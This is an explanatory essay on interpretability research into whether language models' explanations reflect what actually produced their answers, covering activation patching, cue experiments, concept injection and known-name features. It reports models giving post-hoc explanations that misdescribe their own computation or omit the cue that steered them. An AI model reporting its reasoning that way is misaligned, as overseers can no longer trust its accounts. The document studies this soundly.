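### How a cause can reach an explanation

To test for causal access, researchers need to know what caused the answer. Eftekharizadeh supplies the cause by adding a sentence to each multiple-choice question saying that an expert picked one of the wrong options. The model answers, then has to explain its answer in a separate turn.

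Suppose the expert picks (B) and the model follows. The expert's opinion could then influence the explanation by three routes:

- *Through the answer's text.* The opinion led the model to write "(B)", and the explainer builds a case for (B) from that alone.
- *By rereading the prompt.* The expert's sentence is still in the conversation, and the explainer infers from it that the expert probably mattered.
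- *Through answer-time states.* The explainer draws on the activations through which the expert's opinion pushed the network towards (B).

A model has causal access to how it produced an answer only through its internal states from when it answered. Eftekharizadeh's definition also requires the explanation to depend on more than the answer or the cue's words. A model can still explain its answer correctly by rereading the conversation, but so could anyone else who read it. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) therefore scores a model's reports against those of an observer who sees only the visible text.

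A standard tool for separating routes is the *controlled direct effect*, which *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) traces to a paper Robins published in 1986. He considered patients who receive two treatments in turn, and asked whether the first would affect the outcome if everyone received the second. In general, researchers vary a cause X, hold an intermediate variable Z fixed, and measure an outcome Y:

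CDE = E[Y | do(X = x), do(Z = z)] − E[Y | do(X = x*), do(Z = z)]

Here E is the average, x and x* are the two values of the cause, and "do" means the researcher sets the value instead of waiting for it to occur. In the expert example, X is the option the expert picks, Z is the model's answer, and Y is whether the explanation mentions the expert. The researcher writes "(B)" as the answer every time and changes the expert's pick from (B) to (D). Since the answer's text doesn't change, it can't account for any difference between the explanations.

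But even with the answer fixed, changing the expert's sentence can affect the explanation by two routes, because it changes both the prompt the model rereads and the states the network computes from that prompt at answer time. Suppose two models both mention the expert in 30 per cent of explanations when the expert picked (B) and in 10 per cent when the expert picked (D), with the answer fixed at (B). The controlled direct effect is 30 − 10 = 20 percentage points for each, even though one model only rereads the prompt and the other relies on its answer-time states. The researcher can tell them apart only by combining the prompt from one run with the answer-time states from another.

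| Expert's pick in the prompt | Expert's pick in the run that supplied the answer-time states | Rereading model | Model with causal access |
|---|---|---|---|
| (B) | (B) | 30% | 30% |
| (D) | (D) | 10% | 10% |
| (B) | (D) | 30% | 10% |
| (D) | (B) | 10% | 30% |

The first two rows give the controlled direct effect and are identical for both models. In the last two rows, the rereading model follows the prompt and the other model follows the states. A real model might use both routes and give percentages in between.

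### Swapping the states

Researchers can make this swap by *activation patching*, which replaces activations in one forward pass with those from another. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) illustrates it with a model completing "the student will be seen by the ...". In one run, an earlier sentence says a linguist will see the student, and in the other it says an actor will. If patching activations from the linguist run into the actor run makes the model answer "linguist", those activations carry the information that determines its answer.

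The positions researchers patch determine which route they test. In the same paper, the position where patching has an effect moves from the word for the person in early layers to the final token in late ones. In the expert example, patching the expert's sentence would also change what the model can reread. To test the model's states while it was answering, the researcher has to leave that sentence alone and patch the positions where the model produced its answer, as Eftekharizadeh does in his main test.

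Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, use a different method to keep the model from inferring the answer from the text. They keep the prompt the same, alter the model's hidden state at one of ten positions, and ask the model which position they altered. They score only the first token of the reply, so the model can't use its own words as evidence. Success would show that a report can depend on states the text doesn't reveal, though the task doesn't test whether a model can report its reasons for an answer.

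Patching can mislead too, because any foreign activation may disturb the explanation, whatever information it carries. The last row of the invented table helps with this problem, because a patch that merely caused disruption might lower the share of explanations that mention the expert but would be unlikely to raise it from 10 to 30 per cent. Eftekharizadeh adds controls, such as patching in states from a run with a neutral sentence of the same length. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports that different patching methods can support different interpretations, and suggests that some of them may push models outside their normal behaviour.

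Fixing the answer also creates two problems. An expert who picks (D) disagrees with the fixed answer, (B), so an effect might come from the disagreement rather than from (D) in particular. And if the model would have chosen (D) on its own, the researcher is asking it to justify an answer it didn't choose, like the people who were given the wrong photograph.

Condition 2 is especially hard to establish because it says that something is absent. If a patch changes the explanation in the right direction and passes its controls, that is evidence of access, and therefore evidence against the condition. A patch that has no effect is much weaker evidence for the condition, since the information might be in another layer or in a form the patch doesn't capture. Eftekharizadeh's rule is that such a result means only "not established". Repeated failures can make it more likely that access is missing,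 provided that the same methods detect access in a model known to have it.

### Do these conditions ask too much?

Calling a language model's output confabulation, in the minimal sense of the word, does not require a full account of the model's internal workings. Clinicians can apply the word based on what a patient says and what they know of his life, and Henry was described as confabulating without any study of his neurons. The chatbot that invented an article qualifies on the same terms.

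The conditions apply to the further claim that a model says false things for the same reason patients do. Researchers who make claims about why patients say false things also look for evidence of the mechanism. Schnider gave patients his picture task, and Gazzaniga and LeDoux knew what each of P.S.'s hemispheres had seen because they had chosen the pictures. Even in people, a diagnosis doesn't establish the mechanism. Davies cites the neuropsychologist Alfonso Caramazza's warning that patients with the same diagnosis may have different damage, which is why many researchers study them one at a time.

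Clinicians also have background knowledge that we lack for models, so they can usually take for granted what condition 3 makes explicit. Davies describes an assumption of *universality* in cognitive neuropsychology, which holds that all healthy minds have the same basic components, so a missing component counts as abnormal. If healthy people check their memories and Henry accepts "four months", we can reasonably infer that his check failed. We can't assume that a chatbot ever had a check, and another company's model, or the next version of the same one, may work differently.

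The conditions do demand more of models in one respect. If a model's weights are available, researchers can repeat the same conversation and change only the internal states they want to study. Nobody can do this with P.S. to find out whether some trace of the snow reached his speech, though the standard is the same for him.

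## Does a model's explanation draw on what produced its answer?

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They looked for *features*, patterns of activation that respond to something recognisable, such as a number ending in 9, and worked out which features fed into which others. The model reached its answer by two paths at once:

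- One path estimated the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60 led to a feature for sums near 92.
- The other path found only the last digit. A feature for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 led to a feature for sums ending in 5.

The model answered 95, the number ending in 5 closest to 92. When asked how it got there, the model said it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the features that produced "95" formed the same two paths as before, neither of which involved carrying.

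The researchers had evidence that the last-digit feature affects the model's output. The feature also becomes active when the model completes an academic reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year has to be 1995. Replacing it with the feature for 9 plus 9 changed the year to 1998. Models may often do arithmetic in ways nobody teaches. The interpretability company Goodfire describes an addition module that works on several remainders in parallel. For 6 + 8, it separately finds that the sum leaves a remainder of 0 when divided by 2, 4 when divided by 5 and 4 when divided by 10. This method also has no step that corresponds to carrying a 1.

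The researchers attribute the mismatch to the model having learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, most of which presumably describe carrying. It developed its own method of adding during training, and nobody had written that method down for it to imitate. These separate origins make it plausible that either ability could fail without the other, but abilities learned separately can still share information.

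The case also leaves open why the explanation was wrong, because the researchers traced the computation behind "95" but not the one behind the explanation. Information from the two paths may not have reached the later forward passes, or it may have reached them in a form the model couldn't put into words. The model may also have taken the question as a request for the standard method rather than for an account of its own computation. The explanation was right that the model combined the 6 and the 9 to get a 5, but a model that only recited the textbook method would have got that right too. To choose between these possibilities, researchers have to change what caused the answer and see whether the explanation changes with it.

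### An expert who picks the wrong option

Eftekharizadeh attempted this with a simpler cause, a sentence saying that an expert had picked a particular wrong option. He asked four small models 2,116 multiple-choice questions, each with and without the sentence. The number before the "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Increase in choosing the expert's option | Explanations that mention the expert |
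|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 68.3 points | 1.75% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 63.8 points | 0.43% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65.0 points | 6.43% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 29.7 points | 1.37% |

The first three models chose the wrong option about 22 per cent of the time without an expert, and the increases are measured from that baseline. The expert's sentence was plainly a major cause of these models' answers, but they hardly ever mentioned it in their explanations. Qwen3-8B mentioned the expert most often, but mainly when it had not followed the expert's advice (16.7 per cent of explanations, against 3.1 per cent when it had).

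Eftekharizadeh read every apparent mention by hand and searched all 8,464 explanations for mentions that his word patterns had missed. He found eight. In seven of them, his 48-token limit cut the explanation off just before it named the expert. The low rates are therefore not an artefact of the search, although longer explanations might have mentioned the expert.

An explanation that doesn't mention the expert could still have drawn on the internal states through which the expert influenced the answer. Eftekharizadeh therefore examined the models' internal states, and for each kind of internal evidence he added a control that removed the information about which option the expert had picked.

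### Three ways to find a cause that isn't there

He measured most effects by how far they shifted the probabilities for the first word of the explanation. On his scale, 1 is the shift produced by changing the expert's pick in the prompt, say from (B) to (D), while the answer being explained stays at (B).

When a few components of a network account for most of an effect, researchers often treat that as evidence of a mechanism. To check that his method could find a mechanism, Eftekharizadeh first applied it to the answers of Qwen3-1.7B, using a different cue. There, 24 of 476 components recovered 91 per cent of the cue's effect, 2.85 times as much as randomly chosen components of the same kind from the same layers. He had required a ratio of at least 2. For the explanations, the ratio was 2.42 on one set of questions but only 1.85 on another. The effect was also too small compared with its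 variation between questions. Some components matter for writing any fluent sentence, so they will score well on a test like this whatever the model is explaining.

He also copied states from the pass that produced the answer into the pass that produced the explanation, which shifted the explanation by 0.194. Copying states from a run in which the expert had picked a different option shifted it by 0.189. The first shift is therefore little evidence that the explanation uses the states that produced the answer. Almost all of the effect came from putting foreign states into the network, in part because they had landed on the wrong words. After he corrected the alignment, the difference between the two experts was −0.0017, with an uncertainty interval from −0.041 to 0.022. An expert who recommended a nonexistent option produced an effect ten times as large as the real one.

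Eftekharizadeh ran the most targeted test of whether the model's state just before answering contains the expert's pick, and whether the explanation depends on it. A *direction* is a weighted combination of the numbers in a layer, and its value varies from state to state. He fitted directions for the difference between one pick and another. On questions he had not used for fitting, they accounted for 94 to 97 per cent of the variation between paired states, so the pick could clearly be read from the state. He then either erased the state's component along the direction or replaced it with the value from the run with the other pick.

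He used two controls for these edits too. One was a random direction with the statistical shape of the model's real activations. The other was fitted by the same procedure, but after he had scrambled the labels for which option the expert had picked. To pass, the model had to show a clear effect, and the control had to reproduce less than half of it, even at the top of the control's uncertainty interval.

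| Model | Clearest effect of an edit, as a share of changing the expert's pick | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None distinguishable from zero | Nothing for a control to reproduce |
| Qwen3-8B | About 0.01% | Failed, and the edits differed in size |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.28% | Failed: the scrambled direction reproduced 61 to 76% of it |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.05% | Passed when he replaced the value, but the edits differed in size |

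The strongest result was for Llama-3.2-3B, where the real direction had a larger effect than the random one in all three repetitions. With only the random direction as a control, this would have seemed to be a real finding. But a scrambled direction, which carried no information about the expert's pick, had most of the same effect with edits of about the same size. The scrambling wasn't a perfect control, because it also changed which pairs of options the fitting procedure compared. It still shows that most of the effect could have come from the procedure and not from the expert.

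Eftekharizadeh tested Llama-3.2-1B after the others, under the same rules, and it met his criterion. Replacing the value along the real direction shifted the explanation more than either control did in all three repetitions. However, the real replacement changed the state about three times as much as the scrambled control and twelve times as much as the random one, and the size of the edit alone could explain its larger effect. When he erased the direction, the edits were of similar size and there was no clear effect. Erasing had seemed to work on a smaller, earlier set of questions, but effects this small can easily appear in one test and vanish in another. He reports the pass along with these problems and did not change the criterion afterwards.

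By his own rule, causal access is therefore "not established" rather than absent, and that caution is justified. He edited one position in layer 2 or 3, the layer where the expert's pick was easiest to read. The model has done little of the computation that selects an answer by that point, so the states that settled the choice may be in later layers. He showed that his method could find a strong cause behind an answer and that a deliberately large edit could change an explanation. But he had no model whose explanations were known to have causal access, so we can't tell how often these tests would miss such access.

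Changing the pick in the prompt shifts the explanation by 1 on this scale, while the largest edit shifted it by 0.0028. Nearly all of the expert's influence on the explanation's first word must therefore have come through rereading the prompt or through answer-time states that he didn't edit.

The work is a preprint by one author on models far smaller than those people normally use, with their reasoning mode turned off. The expert's sentence is also an artificial cause, and a bias that a model acquired in training might leave different traces. But Eftekharizadeh cites a 2026 study by Sudheendra and Srivastava with a similar pattern, in which information can be present in a network without contributing much to what it writes. They could read from a model's states whether an argument was logically valid even when the model did little better than chance at judging it, but editing those states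 had only weak effects.

### Training a model to describe its own states

The models in these experiments had no training in explaining themselves. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* tests whether such training helps, and whether a model learns to describe its own states more accurately than another model learns to describe them. The features to be explained came from Llama 3.1 8B, and other interpretability methods had already described them. For instance, a feature that is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris" might have the description "city names". The researchers fed a feature into the explaining model as if it were a word in the prompt and trained the model to produce the description.

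They then tested the trained models on features they had held back and on whole activations, which the models had never seen in training. A language model scored each feature description on how well it matched the existing one. For whole activations, the score reflects how well the description predicts which words the activation responds to. Both scores are out of 100, but they are not comparable.

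| Explaining model | Held-back features | Whole activations |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the target itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, with its states first aligned to the target's | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B without training (best of five settings) | 40.1 | 43.3 |
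| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Training nearly doubled the model's score on features. The trained model did much better than a method that copies the nearest known description, so it had learned something general about describing its states. The much larger Llama 3.1 70B did worse than the 8B model at describing the 8B model's states. The paper presents this as support for its privileged access hypothesis, that models can learn to explain their own computations more accurately than other models can.

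The rest of the table suggests a weaker reading, in which the advantage comes from how similarly two models represent things, so a closely related model shares most of it. Llama 3 8B and the Instruct version, both closely related to the target, described the target's features as well as the target did. The 70B model improved greatly once the researchers aligned its states with the target's.

The set-up also differs from an ordinary conversation because the researchers pick out the state and give it to the model, which only has to describe it. When a user asks a chatbot why it named a certain article, the chatbot would have to find the state responsible among everything in the attention cache. The experiment therefore makes it less likely that a model's states can't be put into words at all, but it doesn't show that untrained explanations draw on the right states. The paper also notes that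 training changes the explainer but not the target, so this isn't self-explanation in the strictest sense.

Another of its tasks is closer to Eftekharizadeh's. The explaining model reads a question that includes a hint, such as "Hint: B", and predicts whether the target would answer differently without it. The paper reports an advantage for self-explanation here too. A model could do this by working out what it would answer if the hint were missing. Its report would then be correct and useful, but it would come from a new calculation that need not draw on the states behind the original answer.

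### Who predicts a model best?

Researchers had already disagreed about whether models have privileged access to facts about themselves. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained one model on facts about its own behaviour and a second model on the same facts about the first, then asked both to predict how the first would respond in hypothetical situations. Each model they tested predicted its own behaviour better than a second model could, and they concluded that models have access to facts about themselves that the training data doesn't contain.

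Song and colleagues (2025) object in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* that such an advantage may come from differences between the models. For example, when asked to name a fruit, one model may tend to say "apple" and another "mango" because they learned from different texts. If each is then asked what the other would say, it may guess the fruit it would name itself. Each would therefore predict itself better without consulting any information about itself. This objection fits the finding that closely related models explain a model's features as well as the model itself does, since related models would also tend to name the same fruit.

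Song's group also pointed out that the earlier models needed special training before they showed strong signs of introspection. The group asked models without this training for judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, and compared those judgements with the probabilities the models assign to sentences. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, a model's stated judgements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities.

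Both results could be right, because one concerns models trained to predict their own behaviour and the other concerns untrained reports of what models consider good English. Neither settles whether a model's explanation draws on what produced its answer. A person might correctly predict that she will order the fish and still be wrong about why. And if a model does predict itself by privileged access, it may just be running the computation that would produce the response, whereas a post hoc explanation has to be about a computation that has already taken place.

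### The part of a model's processing that it can report

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the states that a model can put into words and then asked what else those states do, rather than starting with an explanation and looking for its source.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) draws its comparison from *global workspace theory*, a theory of consciousness in neuroscience. The theory holds that many brain processes run separately and outside awareness. The paper gives the example of someone reading a sentence while her brain adjusts her posture without her noticing. According to the theory, information becomes available for speech and deliberate thought when it enters a shared workspace that many other processes can read. The paper takes no position on whether models have experiences,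 and asks only whether some of a model's states play a similar part.

To find reportable states, they measured how a small change in the activations h at layer ℓ and token t would affect the final layer, at that token and at later ones. They averaged the result over a thousand texts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t

The researchers multiply a state by J_ℓ, then apply the network's usual last step for turning numbers into word scores. This method, which they call the *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, gives a ranked list of the words that the state tends to lead to. J_ℓ is averaged across texts because a state could lead to a word in one text for reasons peculiar to that text. With averaging, the list shows words the model is generally in a position to say, even if it never says them.

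Each word in the vocabulary has its own direction in a layer. The researchers use the term *J-space* for the states that can be built from a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. In one experiment, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. "Soccer" appeared in the lens before the model answered. When they swapped the directions for "soccer" and "rugby", the model said "Rugby".

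That test alone wouldn't show that the J-space is special, since other parts of the state might also represent rugby. So for many concepts they split the model's full representation into the part inside the J-space, which accounted for only 6 or 7 per cent of its variance, and the remainder. They then swapped one part at a time, scaling the changes to the same strength:

| What they swapped | Trials in which the new concept reached the model's five most probable answers |
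|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the words themselves | 88% |
| The part of the concept inside the J-space | 59% |
| The part outside the J-space | 5% |

Even the 5 per cent seems to have depended on the J-space. When the researchers held the relevant J-space values fixed, so that later layers could not write the concept back in, the effect disappeared. They got similar results when they injected a concept and asked the model whether it had noticed one.

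The J-space can also hold steps that never appear in the text. When the researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 silently while it copied a sentence about a painting, the lens showed "nine" in the middle layers and then "seven". So at least some intermediate results are in a form that a model could report.

Much of the model's processing happens outside this space. With the J-space suppressed, the model could still write fluently and make many automatic inferences, though it struggled with more complex reasoning. It can also use a property of a text without the word for that property entering the space. When it continued a passage set in the past, it chose a suitable word, but "past" didn't appear in the lens. "Past" did appear when a question before the same passage asked when the events took place.

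In this last experiment, the model made a property reportable when the question called for it, but the question came before the passage. A user who asks "why?" does so after the answer, and because attention is causal, the question cannot move a cause into the J-space at the answer's positions. Later passes would have to work out the label from what remains in the cache, or do without it. If the last-digit path in Claude 3.5 Haiku ran outside the J-space, that could explain why the model recited the schoolbook method. But nobody has reported checking this, and the workspace experiments mostly used a different Claude model.

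In the workspace account, reporting and deliberate reasoning draw on the same small set of states, so the explainer isn't a separate part of the network. A cause that enters the J-space would be available to both, but one that stays outside it could steer an answer and still be hard to report, just as P.S.'s left hand could act on a scene he couldn't describe. A network could then have causal access to some of its reasons but not others, even within a single answer.

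But the experiments don't show that models use their access to explain themselves correctly. In the sport experiment, the model reports which sport it picked, not why. If someone had asked why it picked soccer, it could have made up a reason even though "soccer" was fully available to it. The lens also finds only concepts that correspond to single tokens, and its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, so some of what seems to lie outside the J-space may still be reportable.

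Anthropic did this work on its own models, although readers can apply the lens to models with public weights. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) wrote a commentary on it, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, after several rounds of exchanges with Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, and the work changed partly in response to their questions. Their commentary is useful outside scrutiny, but it isn't an independent replication.

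### How well do models explain themselves?

Most studies of self-explanation look only at what models write. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) used a test that doesn't depend on a model's description of its reasons. A model first classified a text, for example as a positive or negative film review. It then had to change the text just enough to reverse its own answer, and classify the edited version. If the answer changed, the model had correctly identified something its answer depended on.

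Among ten Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 1 billion to over 70 billion weights, the larger ones were much better at this. The rate of successful edits rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Larger models also tended to edit the words that people had marked as evidence.

How the researchers prompted the model also made a difference. When they told it to identify the main reasons for its classification before editing, its edits became smaller and closer to the evidence people had marked, but succeeded less often overall. The explanations looked better to a human reader but were less informative about the model. Keeping the classification and the edit in the same conversation was the most successful approach, with the best results in 12 of 20 comparisons.

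That is what we would expect if the model drew on its answer-time states, which are available only within the same conversation. But the conversation also gives the model more text to work from. A person could also make a model call a glowing film review negative by changing "wonderful" to "dreadful", without knowing anything about the model's states. Larger models may simply be better at judging which words matter to any competent reader. Kalyvas and colleagues warn against treating successful edits as evidence of direct access to a model's reasoning.

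In a small study of more recent models, *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, the independent researcher Lee (2026) showed six models three handwritten exam answers about happiness, by writers aged 17, 28 and 45, and asked them to match each answer to its writer. The answers run against stereotype, because the youngest writer's is the most formal and the oldest writer's is about ice hockey tickets. Random matching would get a third of the answers right on average.

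| Model | Correct matches | Average stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 86% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% |

After most of these sessions, Lee revealed the correct ages and asked the model what had led to its choices. DeepSeek V4, the least accurate and most confident model, referred to stereotypes in 68 of its 114 explanations. These explanations may well be true, since the model did tend to attribute the formal answer to an adult. But by then the conversation contained both its guesses and the correct ages, so a stranger reading the transcript could have reached the same conclusion. Lee counted the explanations by searching for a word stem, and three exam answers are too few to show how often models make this kind of mistake.

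Better explanations from newer models won't settle whether those explanations draw on what produced the answers, because a model that gets better at working out why someone would give a certain answer will also explain its own answers more accurately. Suppose DeepSeek V4 had said that the phrase "I am unsure if I am happy" made it think of an adult, and that deleting the phrase did change its guess. It would then have named a real cause. But it could have found that cause by judging the phrase a second time, with the same weights and the same bias, and only an experiment on its internal states could rule that out.

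## Do language models have a monitor that can fail?

For invented facts, the relevant question is whether anything in the model checks a claim before the model states it. The Anthropic researchers who traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds two numbers also found, in the same March 2025 study, something that may work as such a check. When asked which sport certain people play, the model answered correctly for the basketball player Michael Jordan but declined to answer for Michael Batkin, a name the researchers had made up.

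They traced the difference to two groups of features. *Can't-answer* features are active by default when the model replies to a user, and they push it towards saying that it doesn't have the information. *Known-name* features become active when the model recognises a name, and they suppress the can't-answer features. The model therefore answers the question about Michael Jordan, but the can't-answer features stay active for Michael Batkin, whose name it doesn't recognise. When the researchers artificially activated the known-name features, the model said that Batkin played a particular sport.

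The model can make the same mistake without any interference. When the researchers asked it to name a paper by the computer scientist Andrej Karpathy, it gave a famous one that he didn't write. They think his name was familiar enough to suppress the model's default refusal to answer, even though it couldn't recall any of his papers. Jack Lindsey, who worked on that study, writes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* that the mechanism for recognizing a name appears to be separate from those that retrieve facts about it. If so, the model can recognize a name, recall nothing relevant about it, and invent an answer.

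### Switching "I don't know" on and off

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found a similar mechanism in smaller models. They asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They used *sparse autoencoders*, tools that break activations down into a small number of features, to look for features that separated known names from unknown ones.

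In Gemma 2 2B, a known-name feature was active on LeBron James and *12 Angry Men*. An unknown-name feature was active on Wilson Brown and *20 Angry Men*, a player and a film that don't exist. The same two features distinguished known from unknown names across all four types of name. The researchers also tried 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-name feature was active more often on these titles, and the known-name feature less often.

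The researchers then changed the features in the chat version of Gemma 2 2B and asked it 100 questions about unknown names:

- When they strengthened the unknown-name feature, the model declined almost every question. It also declined to answer about a famous basketball player.
- When they strengthened the known-name feature, the model declined slightly less often. It had refused to answer about Wilson Brown, but now it invented facts about him.
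- When they altered the weights so that no part of the network could write to the unknown-name feature, the model declined far less often.

The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. These interventions are better evidence of a check than the model's refusals alone, because they show that the reply depended on a particular internal signal.

The features came from the base model, the version that has only learned to predict text. That model already distinguished familiar names from unfamiliar ones. Google later trained the chat version on examples that included declining to answer, and Ferrando and colleagues conclude that the chat model learned to use this existing mechanism to decide when to decline.

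The signal also interferes with how the model looks up facts, so it does more than stop a finished answer. Some attention heads in later layers fetch facts about a name, and they attend less to unknown names than to known ones. Strengthening the unknown-name feature reduced their attention even to known names.

### How does this compare with a clinical filter?

Schnider's reality filter, which sorts memories that concern the present from those that don't, is the closest clinical comparison because it too is fast and simple.

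| | Schnider's filter | Known-name mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| What it responds to | Whether a memory concerns the present | Whether a name is familiar |
| When it acts | Before the person recognises what the memory is about | In the middle layers, before the model starts to answer |
| What happens without its signal | The memory feels current | The model declines to answer |
| How it lets an error through | It fails to mark an old memory as out of date | It recognises a name about which the model lacks the fact |
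| Typical error | A real memory in the wrong time | A made-up fact about a familiar name |
| Main evidence | Lesions, brain recordings and recovery | Changing features inside the network |

Like Schnider's filter, the known-name mechanism can work without information about whether a claim is true, so Dalla Barba and La Corte's objection to monitors hardly applies to it.

But their defaults are opposite. A patient who loses the filter treats too many memories as current, whereas a model that lost its known-name features would decline too many questions. Damage would make a model invent more only if it hit the features that make the model decline. Ferrando and colleagues did this by altering the weights.

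The two mechanisms also differ in what they check. Schnider's filter acts on a memory that has come to mind, but the known-name mechanism responds to the name in the question. It resembles a quiz contestant's feeling that she knows the answer, which makes her press the buzzer before she has thought of it. The mechanism determines whether the model attempts an answer, but it may not check the answer that follows. If a monitor has to check what the generator produces, this mechanism is at best a borderline case.

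This could explain why a chatbot with such a mechanism still invents articles. A request for a study of sleep loss among lighthouse keepers contains no unfamiliar name, so the mechanism may have nothing to respond to. The model produces the invented authors' names only while answering, so a check on the question would miss them, and nobody has shown that the known-name mechanism checks names the model has just written.

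For questions about names, there is good evidence of a monitor that normally blocks unsupported claims, which is one of the five conditions. To show that the monitor failed in a particular case, researchers would have to find that the known-name features were active when the model lacked the fact, then suppress those features and see the model decline to answer.

### Signals that don't reach the answer

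Models sometimes carry information about their own errors but make them anyway. Ferrando and colleagues compared right and wrong answers from Gemma 2B's chat version, excluding the questions it declined to answer. Just before the answer began, one feature tended to be more active when the answer would be wrong. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to things that nobody has disclosed or found out, such as the cause of a fire that is still under investigation.

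This feature separated right answers from wrong ones with an *AUROC* of 0.732. The AUROC is the chance that a signal correctly ranks a right answer and a wrong answer, each picked at random. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect signal 1, so this feature was informative but often mistaken.

Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, compared such internal signals with the model's own judgement in three models with 7 to 12 billion weights. They asked each model whether its answer was correct and, separately, averaged the log-probabilities of the words it had produced. They also trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict from a model's activations whether an answer is right. The table gives the AUROC for each method. The probe used there averages the activations at several tokens.

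| Model | Questions | Asking the model | Probability of its words | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fanar 1 9B | TruthfulQA | 0.530 | 0.597 | 0.734 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.672 | 0.774 | 0.765 |
| | Mathematics | 0.635 | 0.757 | 0.833 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | TruthfulQA | 0.537 | 0.591 | 0.761 |
| | TriviaQA | 0.736 | 0.774 | 0.786 |
| | Mathematics | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.699 |
| Gemma 3 12B | TruthfulQA | 0.598 | 0.545 | 0.733 |
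| | TriviaQA | 0.631 | 0.806 | 0.818 |
| | Mathematics | 0.779 | 0.683 | 0.786 |

The probe did better than asking the model in every row, though the difference was tiny for Gemma on mathematics. The difference was largest on TruthfulQA, where the models' own judgements were only slightly better than chance. On TriviaQA, the probe did about as well as the word probabilities, so most of what it detected there was already visible in the output.

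Zhou and colleagues also gave the models passages containing plausible falsehoods. A misleading passage could make a model wrongly answer questions that it had mostly answered correctly without the passage. In all three models, the measured uncertainty was, if anything, lower than before, whereas a monitor that compared the passage with what the model had learned should have raised it. These errors may not be confabulation, however, if de Boer and colleagues' exception for mistakes copied from training text also covers mistakes copied from the prompt.

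If a probe can read a signal that an answer is wrong, but the signal doesn't affect the answer, the model may have a disconnected monitor or no monitor at all. A car whose oil sensor has a cut wire still has a warning system, which someone could reconnect. But a mechanic can tell from blue exhaust smoke that an engine is burning oil even if the car has no such sensor. A probe resembles the mechanic, because it has learned from thousands of marked answers what the activations of a wrong answer look like. The model itself may contain nothing that uses the same information to detect wrong answers.

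To show that a monitor is disconnected, researchers would need evidence that its signal can affect the answer. They could strengthen the signal and see whether the model hedges or declines, or find other circumstances in which the signal has that effect without intervention. Ferrando and colleagues' unknown-name feature meets this standard. The feature that predicted Gemma's errors has only been shown to predict them. Zhou and colleagues leave the use of their signals during generation to future work, so their probes are evidence of usable information but not yet of a monitor.

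G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that signals that are equally easy to read from a model's activations can differ in how much they affect its output. In Llama 3.1 70B, they could read both how uncertain the model was about the next word and how surprising the latest one was. Changing the representation of uncertainty barely affected how widely the model spread its probabilities over possible next words, but greater surprise led to a wider spread when they changed the representation of surprise.

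The best candidate for a disconnected monitor comes from Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who added a concept to the cached numbers from an earlier turn. Their Qwen model, with about 32 billion weights, normally denied any tampering, but its intermediate layers contained clear signs of it, which faded in the last few layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model reported tampering in 39.9 per cent of cases instead of 0.3 per cent, with very few extra false alarms. The signal could therefore reach the answer, but something usually blocked it. But the signal was about tampering, and a model might have no comparable signal for a false reference.

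### A word placed in the model's mouth

Lindsey used a method called *concept injection* to test whether Claude models notice changes to their own states. He recorded a model's activations when someone asked it about a word such as "dust", then subtracted its average activations for other words to get a pattern for that word. He told the model that he might inject a "thought", added the pattern to its activations in some trials, and asked whether it had detected anything. A response counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the word and then identified the concept correctly. If it had mentioned the word first, it could have inferred the injection from its own text.

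Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Lindsey also injected concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the right answer was "no". The model didn't answer "yes" more often, so the injections weren't simply making it more likely to agree. In one failed trial, after an injection of "ocean", the model answered that it detected nothing but added that the ocean remained calm, so the concept had affected its wording without triggering a report.

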